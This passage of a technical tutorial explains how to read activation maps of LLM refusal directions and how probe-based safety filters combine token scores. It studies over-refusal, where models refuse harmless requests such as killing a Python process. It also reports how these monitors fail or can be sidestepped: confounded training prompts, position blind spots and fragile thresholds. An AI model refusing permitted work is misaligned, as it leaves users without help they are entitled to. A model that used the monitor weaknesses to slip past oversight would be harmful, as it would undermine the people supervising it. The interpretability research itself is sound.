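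The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the random network and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they calculated how each of several principal components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, and they coloured the grid cells where the correlation passed the 5% threshold. Some cells were coloured even though the network had never learned anything about films or sentiment. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they do not expect the correlations to survive such a correction. A simple probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and multiple testing does not explain this result.

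Selecting the best result after seeing them all is a less obvious form of the same mistake. For instance, the best of Siu and colleagues' 160 candidate refusal directions would look better than it is if the same prompts were used to choose and evaluate it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compared ways of building probes on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data.

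The new candidates were probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which are learned directions that activations can be decomposed into, with only a few active at a time. These probes scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them to the available methods slightly lowered average test performance. If the researchers had selected methods by test score, adding the new probes could not have lowered the result, because adding options never lowers the best score.

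Examples, like layers, need to be chosen carefully. If a researcher produces 1,000 maps and prints only the three clearest, readers cannot tell what the other 997 look like. Choosing the examples at random, or before computing any maps, avoids this bias towards clear maps.

### Prompt sets that differ in more than harm

Fitting a direction to badly matched prompts can make the colours wrong on every map made with it, because this error affects the direction itself, unlike those described so far.

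Suppose the third number in the toy activations represents software, and many of the harmful prompts are about hacking. The harmful average rises from (4, 5, 2) to (4, 5, 6), while the harmless average stays at (1, 1, 2). The difference is now (3, 4, 4), which is about (0.47, 0.62, 0.62) when scaled to length 1. With this direction, "process" scores 3.6 and "kill" only 2.8. On the map, "process" would appear to be the reason the model refused the Python question, although only the prompts used to fit the direction have changed.

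Common training sets can lead to this kind of error. Zhong and Li took their harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and their harmless ones from Alpaca. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained probes on 300 prompts from each of these collections and warned that the label "harmful" coincides with the source of the prompt. A probe can therefore succeed by recognising the source, topic or phrasing.

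*False Sense of Security* (2025) tested how much probes for malicious requests rely on such differences. In one comparison, with Dolly as the source of harmless prompts, the probes were at least 99.3% accurate on four collections of malicious prompts. On cleaned versions of the collections, which control for superficial patterns, accuracy fell to between 18% and 37%. Guessing would give 50%, so the probes were systematically applying the wrong label. The paper attributes this to the probes having learned the typical phrasing of instructions and individual trigger words.

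That result does not mean every harmfulness direction is just a list of words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared its probes with classifiers that used only the words of the prompt. The probes did clearly better on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of their advantage disappeared on an independent set. The paper concludes that the probes detect more than the words, but "only partly".

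Better-matched prompts reduce the problem. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses groups of four prompts that share a topic and a form. The model refuses one because it lacks the knowledge and another because the request is unsafe, and each of these has a control that doesn't call for refusal. One template asks how to find a target's phone number, and only the target changes. Subtracting the controls largely cancels out topic and phrasing and gives a separate direction for each kind of refusal. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" are less well matched, because changing the noun changes the topic from software to people as well as making the request harmful.

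### What an untrained network can produce

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to test whether an explanation of an image classifier depends on what the model has learned. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that seem relevant to the classifier's output. They are meant to measure influence rather than the intensity of a concept, but the same tests can be applied to activation intensity maps.

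In the first test, the researchers gradually replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the layer nearest the output. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same, even though the network could no longer classify anything. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

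With two other methods, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The maps still correlated with the originals when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. A colour scale that shows only the size of a score would have hidden that drop.

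The second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels. The network memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant, so the explanation looked plausible even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object in these images, and their maps were visibly different from those of a random network. If an image contains only one object, a good explanation may look like an outline of that object. A short prompt with a single alarming word could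 cause the same confusion, so it makes a poor test of an activation map.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the comparison to language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For comparison, they used versions with random weights, with or without the original token embeddings (each token's starting vector), and the models before any training. Their control was a trained model that received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

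A larger language model then wrote a description of each feature based on the texts the feature highlighted, and used the description to judge whether new highlights were correct. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of features from trained and random networks overlapped, while those from the noise control were close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models. So a feature can highlight text consistently enough to be easily described even if it comes from an untrained network.

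Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained models, the spread increased with depth, which suggests more abstract features, whereas features in the random ones tended to respond to one token or a few. A random network can therefore easily produce a feature that highlights "kill" wherever it occurs. A feature that highlighted "kill", "murder" and "end his life" but not "kill a process" would be much stronger evidence of something learned in training. The researchers claim that high average scores for the descriptions are not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models, but they do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing real.

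*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. One runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on B randomised copies, and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. The paper applied the test with 100 copies to three probing tasks. On the film reviews, every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. On parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies.

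The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings and, by the end of the network, clearly better than the random layers.

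Comparing a probe's performance on a trained network and a random one measures how much the trained layers add. The information may still be present when the probe does no better on the trained network, because words like "awful" already indicate a good deal about a review, and random layers pass much of that on. If a refusal direction separated AdvBench from Alpaca equally well in a random copy, for instance, its accuracy could not show that the trained model had detected which requests were harmful. None of the three tasks concerned harmfulness or refusal, though, so the results don't establish how much of a typical refusal map depends on training.

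### Controls for a published map

**Random directions.** The easiest control is to redraw the map with many random directions of length 1. If the same columns stand out, whether in red or blue, the cause is probably the length of the activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used random directions to check a probe that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary conversations. Over ten repetitions, the AUROC stayed close to 0.5 at every layer of six models, compared with at least 0.7 for the fitted direction. The narrow spread is more informative than the average, which would be near 0.5 anyway because a direction and its opposite are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to 1. The control shows that an arbitrary direction doesn't separate the two sets, but the fitted direction could still be detecting some difference between the two sources other than testing.

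*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations. This adds little when the direction is a difference of means, because refitting the direction after the rotation leaves every score unchanged, and keeping the old direction amounts to using a random one.

**Shuffled labels.** The researcher assigns the labels "harmful" and "harmless" at random, fits the direction again and tests it on new prompts. This checks whether the fitting procedure can score well even when the labels carry no information, for example because test examples leaked into the training data. *To See or To Please* (2026) ran this test on probes for models that process both images and text. With random labels, accuracy was at most 53% at every layer, while probes trained on the real labels reached at least 99% on the same activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes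 a related measure called selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on a control task with random labels. Neither method detects whether harmful and harmless prompts also differ in style, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to style as well as to harm.

For that reason, *Excess Separability* (2026) requires a second control in addition to the random labels, which is the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise compares its probes with a classifier that uses only the text. A probe that does no better than such a classifier gives no evidence that the model has inferred anything beyond the wording.

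The researcher should repeat the whole procedure, including the fitting and any choice of layer, on randomised copies of the network. Copies with random embeddings test whether the result depends on training at all, and copies that keep the trained embeddings test whether the trained layers above add anything to them. Even if the trained network gives a better result than both kinds of copy, this does not show that it uses the concept when it decides to refuse. The copies need no training, so the test takes little extra compute.

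Researchers should fit the direction on one set of prompts, choose the layer and token on a second, and evaluate the result on a held-out third set, ideally from a different source. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests its probes by leaving out entire datasets, which is a stricter test than leaving out random prompts from the same collection. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a decision threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another. A map whose colours change from blue to red at such a threshold can therefore be misleading on new text, even if the direction still ranks prompts correctly.

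The caption should state whether the colours show dot products or cosines, which score counts as neutral, which values the end colours represent, and whether the scale differs between layers. It should also list any omitted tokens, especially the start token. Two maps shown side by side need the same scale. For the Python question, a caption could read, "Dot product with the layer-12 refusal direction; white = 3.9, the midpoint between the two training averages; full red = 6.4, the harmful average; start token omitted."

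## What maps show about a model's refusal

Even a map that passes these controls shows only the tokens and layers that its maker chose to colour. This choice matters for refusals because harmfulness and refusal are easiest to read at different tokens, and their readability changes as the model computes its answer.

### Two positions at the end of the prompt

A well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so if its activations on ordinary prompts fall into two groups, the groups could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* addressed this problem by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests from XSTest that it refused.

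The researchers used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model had refused and for harmless requests that it had answered. They then checked which of these two averages the activation h for each mistake was closer to:

s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

If the activations are grouped by harmfulness, a wrongly refused harmless request should have a negative score. If they are grouped by refusal, its score should be positive. The answer depended on the token:

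| Mistake | Closer average at the last token of the request | Closer average at the last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Suppose a model refuses the Python question, and its activation at the question mark has a cosine of 0.5 with the first average and 0.7 with the second. At the last post-instruction token, the cosines are 0.7 and 0.4. These invented numbers give scores of −0.2 at the question mark and +0.3 at the post-instruction token. A map of only the question mark would show no sign of the refusal. If the map instead covered only the post-instruction token, it would be red, and a reader might conclude that the model mistook the question for a dangerous one.

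The table shows averages, and individual mistakes often don't fit the pattern. The researchers also averaged the score at the last token of each request over all layers and classified the request as harmful if the result was positive. Among harmless requests that the models refused, this method classified 100% as harmless in Llama 2, 91.6% in Qwen2 and 78.5% in Llama 3. Among harmful requests that the models answered, it classified 93.9% as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. The models may not have represented the harm at all in many of these requests. The researchers acknowledge that zero may instead be the wrong dividing line.

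The post-instruction tokens also affect whether the model refuses. When the researchers removed them from the prompt, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3. The researchers suggest that the refusal signal may not form until the model has processed these tokens. But all three models still refused most of the requests without them, so this can't be the whole explanation. Removing part of a model's training format could also disrupt its behaviour in other ways.

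A third position can matter in longer prompts. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) swapped activations between harmful and harmless versions of a prompt and found the largest effect on refusal at the tokens, such as a question mark, immediately after the decisive word. In the Python question, the question mark is also the last token of the request. If the decisive word comes early in a long request, a map of only the final tokens would miss the position with the largest effect.

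The choice of layer affects how distinct harmfulness and refusal look. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last post-instruction token in Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine similarity between the two peaked around layer 12 and fell in the late layers, leaving the directions nearly perpendicular by layer 27. The researchers report the same pattern in five model families. A refusal map at layer 12 would therefore also show a good deal of harmfulness, while one at layer 27 would separate the two better. However, Chua and colleagues fitted both directions on the same harmful and harmless prompts, so the names "harmfulness" and "refusal" are based on token position rather than on prompts where only one of the two was present.

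Chua and colleagues also looked for harmfulness in the model's reply, averaging activations over its first 32 tokens. Some disguised harmful requests had a low harmfulness score at the end of the request but a higher one once the model began writing the harmful answer. A map that covers only the prompt would not show this increase.

### Before and during the reasoning

A refusal is often predictable before the model writes anything. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026) trained linear probes on the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether the model would refuse. The probes' AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996 on seven open models.

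Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so they could in principle change their decision about whether to refuse along the way. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They collected replies to 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts, and counted a final answer as a refusal if at least three of four automatic classifiers labeled it as one.

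In all four models, probes trained at 20 equally spaced positions, from the start of the user's request to the end of the prompt, predicted the outcome poorly over most of the prompt and much better near the end. Some of this rise is inevitable, because activations at early tokens contain no information about later words. The rise therefore doesn't show that the model delayed a decision it could have made earlier.

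At the first token of the reasoning, the probes' AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, and the best probe's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on refusals and non-refusals) was about 88%. With all prompts pooled, a classifier trained only on the text of that token had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.52 for three of the models and 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B. The text of the first token was therefore little or no help in predicting refusal, so the probes must have used other information in the activation.

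This control doesn't rule out that the probes relied on the wording of the request. By the first reasoning token, the model has processed the entire prompt, so a probe could learn that questions about weapons usually end in refusal. A classifier trained on the text of the prompt would have tested this. Predicting an outcome also doesn't show that the model has settled on it, since most people could predict from the request alone that a chatbot will refuse "How do I kill a person?"

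The researchers then followed the activations through the reasoning. At each point t, they measured how far apart the eventual refusals and non-refusals were:

J(t) = |μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)|² / V(t)

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average activations of the two groups, and V is the total variance within them. J was high at the start of the reasoning, dropped through the middle and rose again towards the end. Ri and colleagues call this dip the "refusal valley".

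A natural reading is that the model has an initial inclination, becomes undecided while it weighs the request, and then makes up its mind. They tested this by sampling eight reasoning traces for each prompt, cutting each one off at several points and generating eight final answers from every cut. If a share q of those answers are refusals, the formula

4q(1 − q)

gives 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. If each answer were a coin flip, the average would be 0.875. After only 20% of the reasoning, it was below 0.2 in all four models. A single dissenting answer out of eight already gives 0.44, so more than half of the shortened traces must have led to the same outcome all eight times.

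The outcome was therefore mostly fixed during the stretch where the activations of the two groups were hardest to tell apart. That stretch would probably be pale on a map, but the pale color would not mean that the outcome was still undetermined.

J may have dipped because the variance within the groups grew as the traces moved on to different subjects. If the two averages stay 5 units apart while the variance rises from 25 to 100, J falls from 1 to 0.25. The model also doesn't need to carry the coming refusal in every token's activation, since attention can retrieve it from earlier tokens. Finally, Ri and colleagues measured only the last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next word, so the outcome may have been easier to read in earlier layers.

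*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found a similar dip for harmfulness in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, although probes could still detect it better than chance at every position tested. The paper also measured how strongly different parts of the model push its activations towards refusal. The push from the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to a median score of 16.76 at the start of the answer. The push from attention showed no comparable increase.

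If these findings also hold for the models that Ri and colleagues studied, a refusal map of a reasoning trace could be pale for hundreds of tokens and turn red just as the answer begins. The refusal would look like a last-minute decision, even though the outcome had been nearly certain since the first fifth of the trace.

The text of the reasoning can be just as misleading. For example, a model might write that killing sounds violent, and then that the question is only about software. Ri and colleagues had three other language models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards answering or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning traces switched sides at least once. They generated 100 final answers from the text before each switch and another 100 from the text after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on how often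 the model refused, though this test could miss small effects. About three quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. If a map changes colour at such a sentence, that change may not affect the outcome either.

Reasoning can still matter. Turning it on changed the majority outcome for up to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The significant switches were rare, but nearly all moved the answer in the direction the text suggested. The study covered only open models of moderate size, so larger ones may behave differently.

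### When "sorry" becomes the top word

Another way to follow a refusal through the layers is to see which word the model would write if it stopped at each one. The logit lens, a method from 2020, takes the activation x_l after layer l and applies the model's own final step for choosing a word:

word scores = W_U · RMSNorm(x_l)

The matrix W_U has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and each token's score is the dot product of its row with the rescaled activation. A map for "sorry" is therefore a kind of concept map whose direction comes from the model's own weights instead of a set of contrasting prompts.

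Howard and colleagues applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 blocks (whole layers, each with attention and feed-forward parts). They examined 17 refusals of harmful requests, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I". At the position just before "sorry", that word was the top prediction in none of the refusals at block 18, in 14 at block 22, and in all 17 by block 23. The next word that signaled refusal, such as "cannot", ranked first in 10 cases at block 22 and in 15 at the final block.

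Howard and colleagues say that their result does not identify a causal decision point, so it does not show that the model decides to refuse at block 22. The token position is one reason for caution. By the time the model predicts "sorry", it has already written "I'm", and a probe could have predicted the refusal before that. The late blocks may only determine the wording of a refusal that was already coming.

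The logit lens can also make a concept seem to appear later than it does. W_U is matched to the activations of the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information in a form that W_U can't decode. A probe could detect a refusal at block 12 while the logit lens still ranks unrelated words first.

Probes, by contrast, can detect a concept very early for uninteresting reasons. Howard and colleagues trained another set of probes to sort harmful prompts into ten categories, such as violence and harassment. At the last token of the prompt, the average AUROC was already 0.903 at the first block (block 0) and rose only to 0.937 at block 22. After so little processing, the probes were presumably relying mostly on the prompt's vocabulary. A bright layer may therefore reflect words in the prompt if it is early, or words the model is about to write if it is late.

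*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar split in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only some of its components. Harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart at layer 9, where the gap was 0.95 standard deviations, which the paper calls weak. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, and this change grew in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

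Some of that growth may occur because activations generally get longer with depth, which doesn't affect the angle. The angle is close to 90 degrees, unlike in Llama-3.1-8B, where the harmfulness and refusal directions were close together in the middle layers. Researchers therefore have to check the depth at which a map separates the two concepts for each model.

### Which components push towards refusal

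Since the residual stream is a sum, a refusal score can be split exactly into the contributions of the model's components. For a refusal direction v,

h · v = x_0 · v + o_1 · v + o_2 · v + … + o_n · v

where x_0 is the token's starting vector and each o is now the output of one attention or feed-forward block. An ordinary map shows only the total.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) examined these contributions in four open models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. The largest individual contributions to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts came from attention blocks. Several of these blocks pushed towards refusal on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones their push disappeared or reversed. The feed-forward blocks generally pushed towards refusal on both kinds of prompt. The researchers call this a "tonic",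 or always present, signal.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a map:

| Request | Feed-forward | Attention | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Harmless | 3 | −1 | 2 |

If white means zero, the harmless request appears pink because the feed-forward blocks add the same amount to every request's score. That amount is the harmless request's entire score, and attention accounts for all of the difference of 5 between the two requests. A pink cell at the end of the Python question could therefore reflect only this constant amount. Setting white to the average score of ordinary harmless requests at the same token would remove it from the map.

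Real models are more complicated than this example. The components Siu and colleagues selected for analysis together accounted for only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction. In Qwen3-4B, two of the feed-forward blocks worked against the direction. The results are also averages over many prompts, so they can't show which component was responsible for a particular refusal.

Siu and colleagues found that attention separates harmful from harmless prompts, whereas in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* the feed-forward blocks produced the surge towards refusal at the start of the answer. These findings may be compatible because the two papers measured different things. Siu and colleagues looked at the end of the prompt and counted only the components before a chosen layer, between the 13th and the 19th depending on the model. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* looked at the start of the answer and added up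 the contributions of all the layers. Both results would fit a sequence in which attention first brings information about harm to the end of the prompt and feed-forward blocks later turn it into a refusal, but neither paper tests the whole sequence in the same models.

### Refusals of harmless requests

The maps discussed so far mostly use a direction fitted on correct refusals of harmful requests. Such a direction may be a poor guide to the mistaken refusal of the Python question.

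Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared over-refusal with correct refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model ordinary tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, sometimes with alarming text to work on. For example, they asked it for the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" They counted any refusal of such a task as over-refusal, however harmful the text, because the task itself was harmless. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for answered harmless prompts from the average for over-refused prompts and from the average for correctly refused harmful prompts.

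The direction for harmful requests was much the same across tasks, but the one for over-refusal varied. At layer 17, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.41. The over-refused prompts also varied in more ways than the harmful requests, with more principal components needed to account for 80% of their variance.

In the middle layers, activations clustered mainly by task. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the members of a group are close to each other and far from other groups. The score was 0.45 for tasks, but only 0.17 for refused and answered prompts within a task. The activations for a wrongly refused translation request therefore differed only by a small shift from those for translation requests that the model answered.

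These results rest on 48 over-refusals, 28 in translation and 20 in sentiment analysis. The two other harmless tasks, decoding ciphers and answering questions about documents, had no over-refusals but supplied many of the answered prompts used for comparison. Because the formula for the over-refusal direction pools the tasks, part of that direction may reflect differences between tasks, such as translation and cipher-breaking. The true overlap with the direction for harmful requests could therefore be higher than 0.41.

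The grouping by task also has a partly superficial cause. All prompts for a task shared an instruction template, and a probe identified the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer. Another probe distinguished over-refusals from correct refusals almost perfectly from the first layer on. Maskey and colleagues warn that this second probe may have relied on differences in wording, since the two sets of prompts came from different sources.

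If a cosine of 0.41 did apply to the Python question, a map could make the refusal look much weaker than it was. If the mistaken refusal shifted the activation by 5 units along the over-refusal direction, the standard refusal score would rise by only about 2, whereas an equal shift along the standard direction would raise it by 5. On a colour scale set by harmful requests, the last token could be pale pink even though the model was about to refuse. A reader might wrongly conclude that something outside the model, such as a separate filter, had stopped the answer.

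*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives some reason to expect a brighter cell. In that study, harmless XSTest requests that the model refused were closer on average to refused harmful requests at the last post-instruction token. The Python question resembles those prompts more than it resembles a translation task with a fixed template. But a request can be closer to one average than to another without having a large score, so a modest overlap between the two kinds of refusal could produce that result.

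A better comparison for the Python question would be other questions about stopping programs. If the model refuses "How do I kill a Python process?" but answers "How do I end a Python process?", subtracting their activations at the post-instruction tokens would make a small shift towards refusal easier to see, because the prompts are so similar. One pair could still mislead, because "kill" and "end" also differ in ways unrelated to refusal, so the researcher would need many pairs with different verbs and programs.

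## Explaining the verdict of a probe-based filter

If a probe-based filter blocks the Python question, a map of the probe's own scores can explain that decision much more precisely than any map can explain a model's refusal. But a linear probe can score every token, and the filter has to combine those scores into a single verdict for the whole text, so the reader also has to know how it combines them.

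### Four rules for combining token scores

A linear probe gives the activation h_t of token t the score

s_t = w · h_t + b

with w and b as before. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared several ways of turning the scores of all T tokens into a single score S. The table applies four of them to the toy scores from earlier, 0.6 for "How", 3.6 for "kill" and 1.4 for "process", as if these were the whole text. The filter raises an alarm above 1.5.

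| Rule | Formula | Toy example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | S = s_T | 1.4 | Pass |
| Mean | S = (1/T) Σ_t s_t | (0.6 + 3.6 + 1.4) / 3 = 1.87 | Flag |
| Rolling | S = the highest average of any W neighbouring scores | (3.6 + 1.4) / 2 = 2.5 | Flag |
| Attention-weighted | S = Σ_t a_t s_t | 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 2.86 | Flag |

The rolling example uses a window of two tokens (W = 2). In the attention-weighted rule, a second learned vector q determines how much each token counts:

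a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)

These weights always add up to 1. The weights in the example are invented.

The same three token scores trigger an alarm under three of the rules but not under the fourth. In practice the differences are larger, because developers usually train w separately for each rule, which changes the token scores too. A map of token scores doesn't explain a verdict unless its caption gives the rule and the threshold.

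### What each token contributed

The mean is the easiest rule to explain because the score is a sum with one term per token:

S = s_1/T + s_2/T + … + s_T/T

"How" contributes 0.2, "kill" 1.2 and "process" about 0.47, which add up to 1.87. Without the term for "kill", the total is 0.67, and the filter lets the question through. Averaging over the two remaining tokens instead of all three gives 1.0, which is also below the threshold.

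A token's percentage of the total score is not a reliable measure of its responsibility for that score, because the percentage depends on an arbitrary zero. Here "kill" has 64% of the score (3.6 out of 5.6). If the developer added 10 to both the constant b and the threshold, the filter would make exactly the same decisions, but the token scores would be 10.6, 13.6 and 11.4, and the share for "kill" would drop to 38%.

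Measuring from the threshold τ avoids the problem:

S − τ = (1/T) Σ_t (s_t − τ)

The contributions are now −0.3 for "How", +0.7 for "kill" and −0.03 for "process". They add up to 0.37, the amount by which the question exceeded the threshold, and they stay the same if the developer shifts b and τ together. For a mean probe, white should mark the threshold. If white marked zero instead, "process" would be pale red, as if it supported the alarm, even though its score was below 1.5 and pulled the average down slightly.

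These contributions add up only before the filter converts the score to a probability with σ. The conversion never changes which of two texts scores higher, so it doesn't affect the verdict, but averaging the probabilities of single tokens does not give the probability of the text.

The other rules need more care. A rolling probe's score comes entirely from the highest-scoring window, so a reviewer has a specific phrase to check. But if a second window also exceeds the threshold, the alarm would have gone off without the first. For the attention-weighted probe, removing "kill" gives a score of 0.34 if the other weights stay the same, or 1.13 if they are rescaled to sum to 1. Both scores are below the threshold here, but in a closer case the two methods could give different answers about whether the word was decisive.

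Some filters replace the linear formula with a small neural network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that pass each token's activation through such a network before combining the results. If the probe averages these results, its score is still an exact sum of contributions from each token. But no single direction reproduces the token scores, so a map has to show the network's output for each token instead of the token's projection onto a direction.

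A linear probe also ignores most of what an activation contains. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) call the directions that have no effect on a set of probes the "probe-invisible subspace". The third number in the toy activations is an example. It is correct to leave this number out of a map of the probe's verdict because it cannot affect that verdict, but leaving it out of a map of the model's refusal could hide something that contributed to the refusal.

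### Dropping a term is not deleting a word

The split is exact, but it divides the score among positions, and attention has already moved information between them. Part of the 1.4 at "process" may be there because "kill" came before it, and dropping the term for "kill" doesn't remove that part.

Suppose a user replaces "kill" with "stop" and the model runs again. The score for "How" stays at 0.6, because "How" comes first. If "stop" scores 0.3 and "process" falls to 0.6, the mean is 0.5. The change has then lowered the mean by 1.37, more than the 1.2 that the split assigned to "kill". The score for "process" could also rise, for instance if the model now represented the word in its industrial sense. If it rose to 4.2, the mean would be 1.7, and the filter would flag the question, although the split suggested that it would be safe without "kill".

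Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of token order in vision-language models in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. When the image came before the user's request, changing the request left the activations at the image tokens exactly the same in every layer. When the request came first, changing it altered these activations in deep layers by up to 155.7. A filter that averages only over image tokens therefore cannot respond to the request if the image comes first.

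When a probe reads only the last token, splitting its score by token is exact but useless as an explanation. The whole score goes to the final token, which may be a chat-format marker that ends every request. The information that raised the score came from earlier in the request, and finding which words supplied it requires masking or replacing words and rerunning the model.

### Accuracy, false alarms and timing

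How much an explanation matters depends partly on how often the filter is wrong. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared the four kinds of probe with two filters that read only the text. The probes used activations from layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and were trained on up to 20,000 labelled exchanges, half of them safe. One text filter was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. The other was Qwen3Guard, a 4-billion-parameter model built for filtering.

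The test responses came from prompts designed to get past the model's safeguards. In the first test, each filter scored 829 complete responses. In the second, it scored 518 responses as they grew, once every 32 characters. The researchers set the thresholds using separate responses, aiming for false alarms on 5% of the safe ones.

| Filter | AUROC, complete responses | Harmful / safe flagged, complete | Harmful / safe flagged, while growing | Median position of first alarm |
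|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 98.6% / 19.0% | 90.8% / 8.1% | 29.1% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 95.4% / 10.4% | 61.8% / 14.5% | 25.7% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 96.2% / 12.2% | 91.3% / 1.7% | 14.3% |
| Attention-weighted probe | 0.965 | 96.8% / 14.5% | 82.4% / 4.7% | 15.4% |
| Trained text filter | 0.995 | 98.3% / 6.2% | 57.5% / 16.3% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 96.8% / 5.6% | 94.8% / 5.8% | 3.4% |

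The text filters were more accurate on complete responses. The mean probe had the highest AUROC of the four probes, but it flagged 19% of the safe responses, almost four times the target. The threshold for complete responses was set using only 51 safe examples, so one unusual response could move it considerably. An AUROC near 1 therefore doesn't guarantee few false alarms, and whether a harmless request is blocked depends on the threshold as well as the probe.

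The rolling probe performed best of the four on incomplete responses. It averages 16 tokens at a time, so a harmful passage can trigger it even if the text before the passage was harmless. Among the harmful responses that each filter caught, the rolling probe's median first alarm came about 14.3% of the way through the text by character count, compared with 29.1% for the mean probe and 3.4% for Qwen3Guard. Guan and colleagues caution that an early alarm does not necessarily come before the harmful content.

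The rolling probe's low false-alarm rate is somewhat uncertain because the test included only 172 safe responses. The probe wrongly flagged three of them (1.7%), and Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged ten (5.8%).

An explanation of an early alarm should use only the tokens that existed when the alarm went off. If a mean probe stops a response at character 291, a map of a completed version would include words that did not affect the verdict, and the average over the completed text might be below the threshold.

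The main argument for probes is that they add little computation. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe. That advantage disappears if the operator has to run the text through a second model to get the activations. Guan and colleagues tested this setup by replaying responses from a much smaller Qwen model through the 32-billion-parameter one. The rolling probe caught 76.9% of the harmful responses as they grew, while the mean probe caught only 2.4%.

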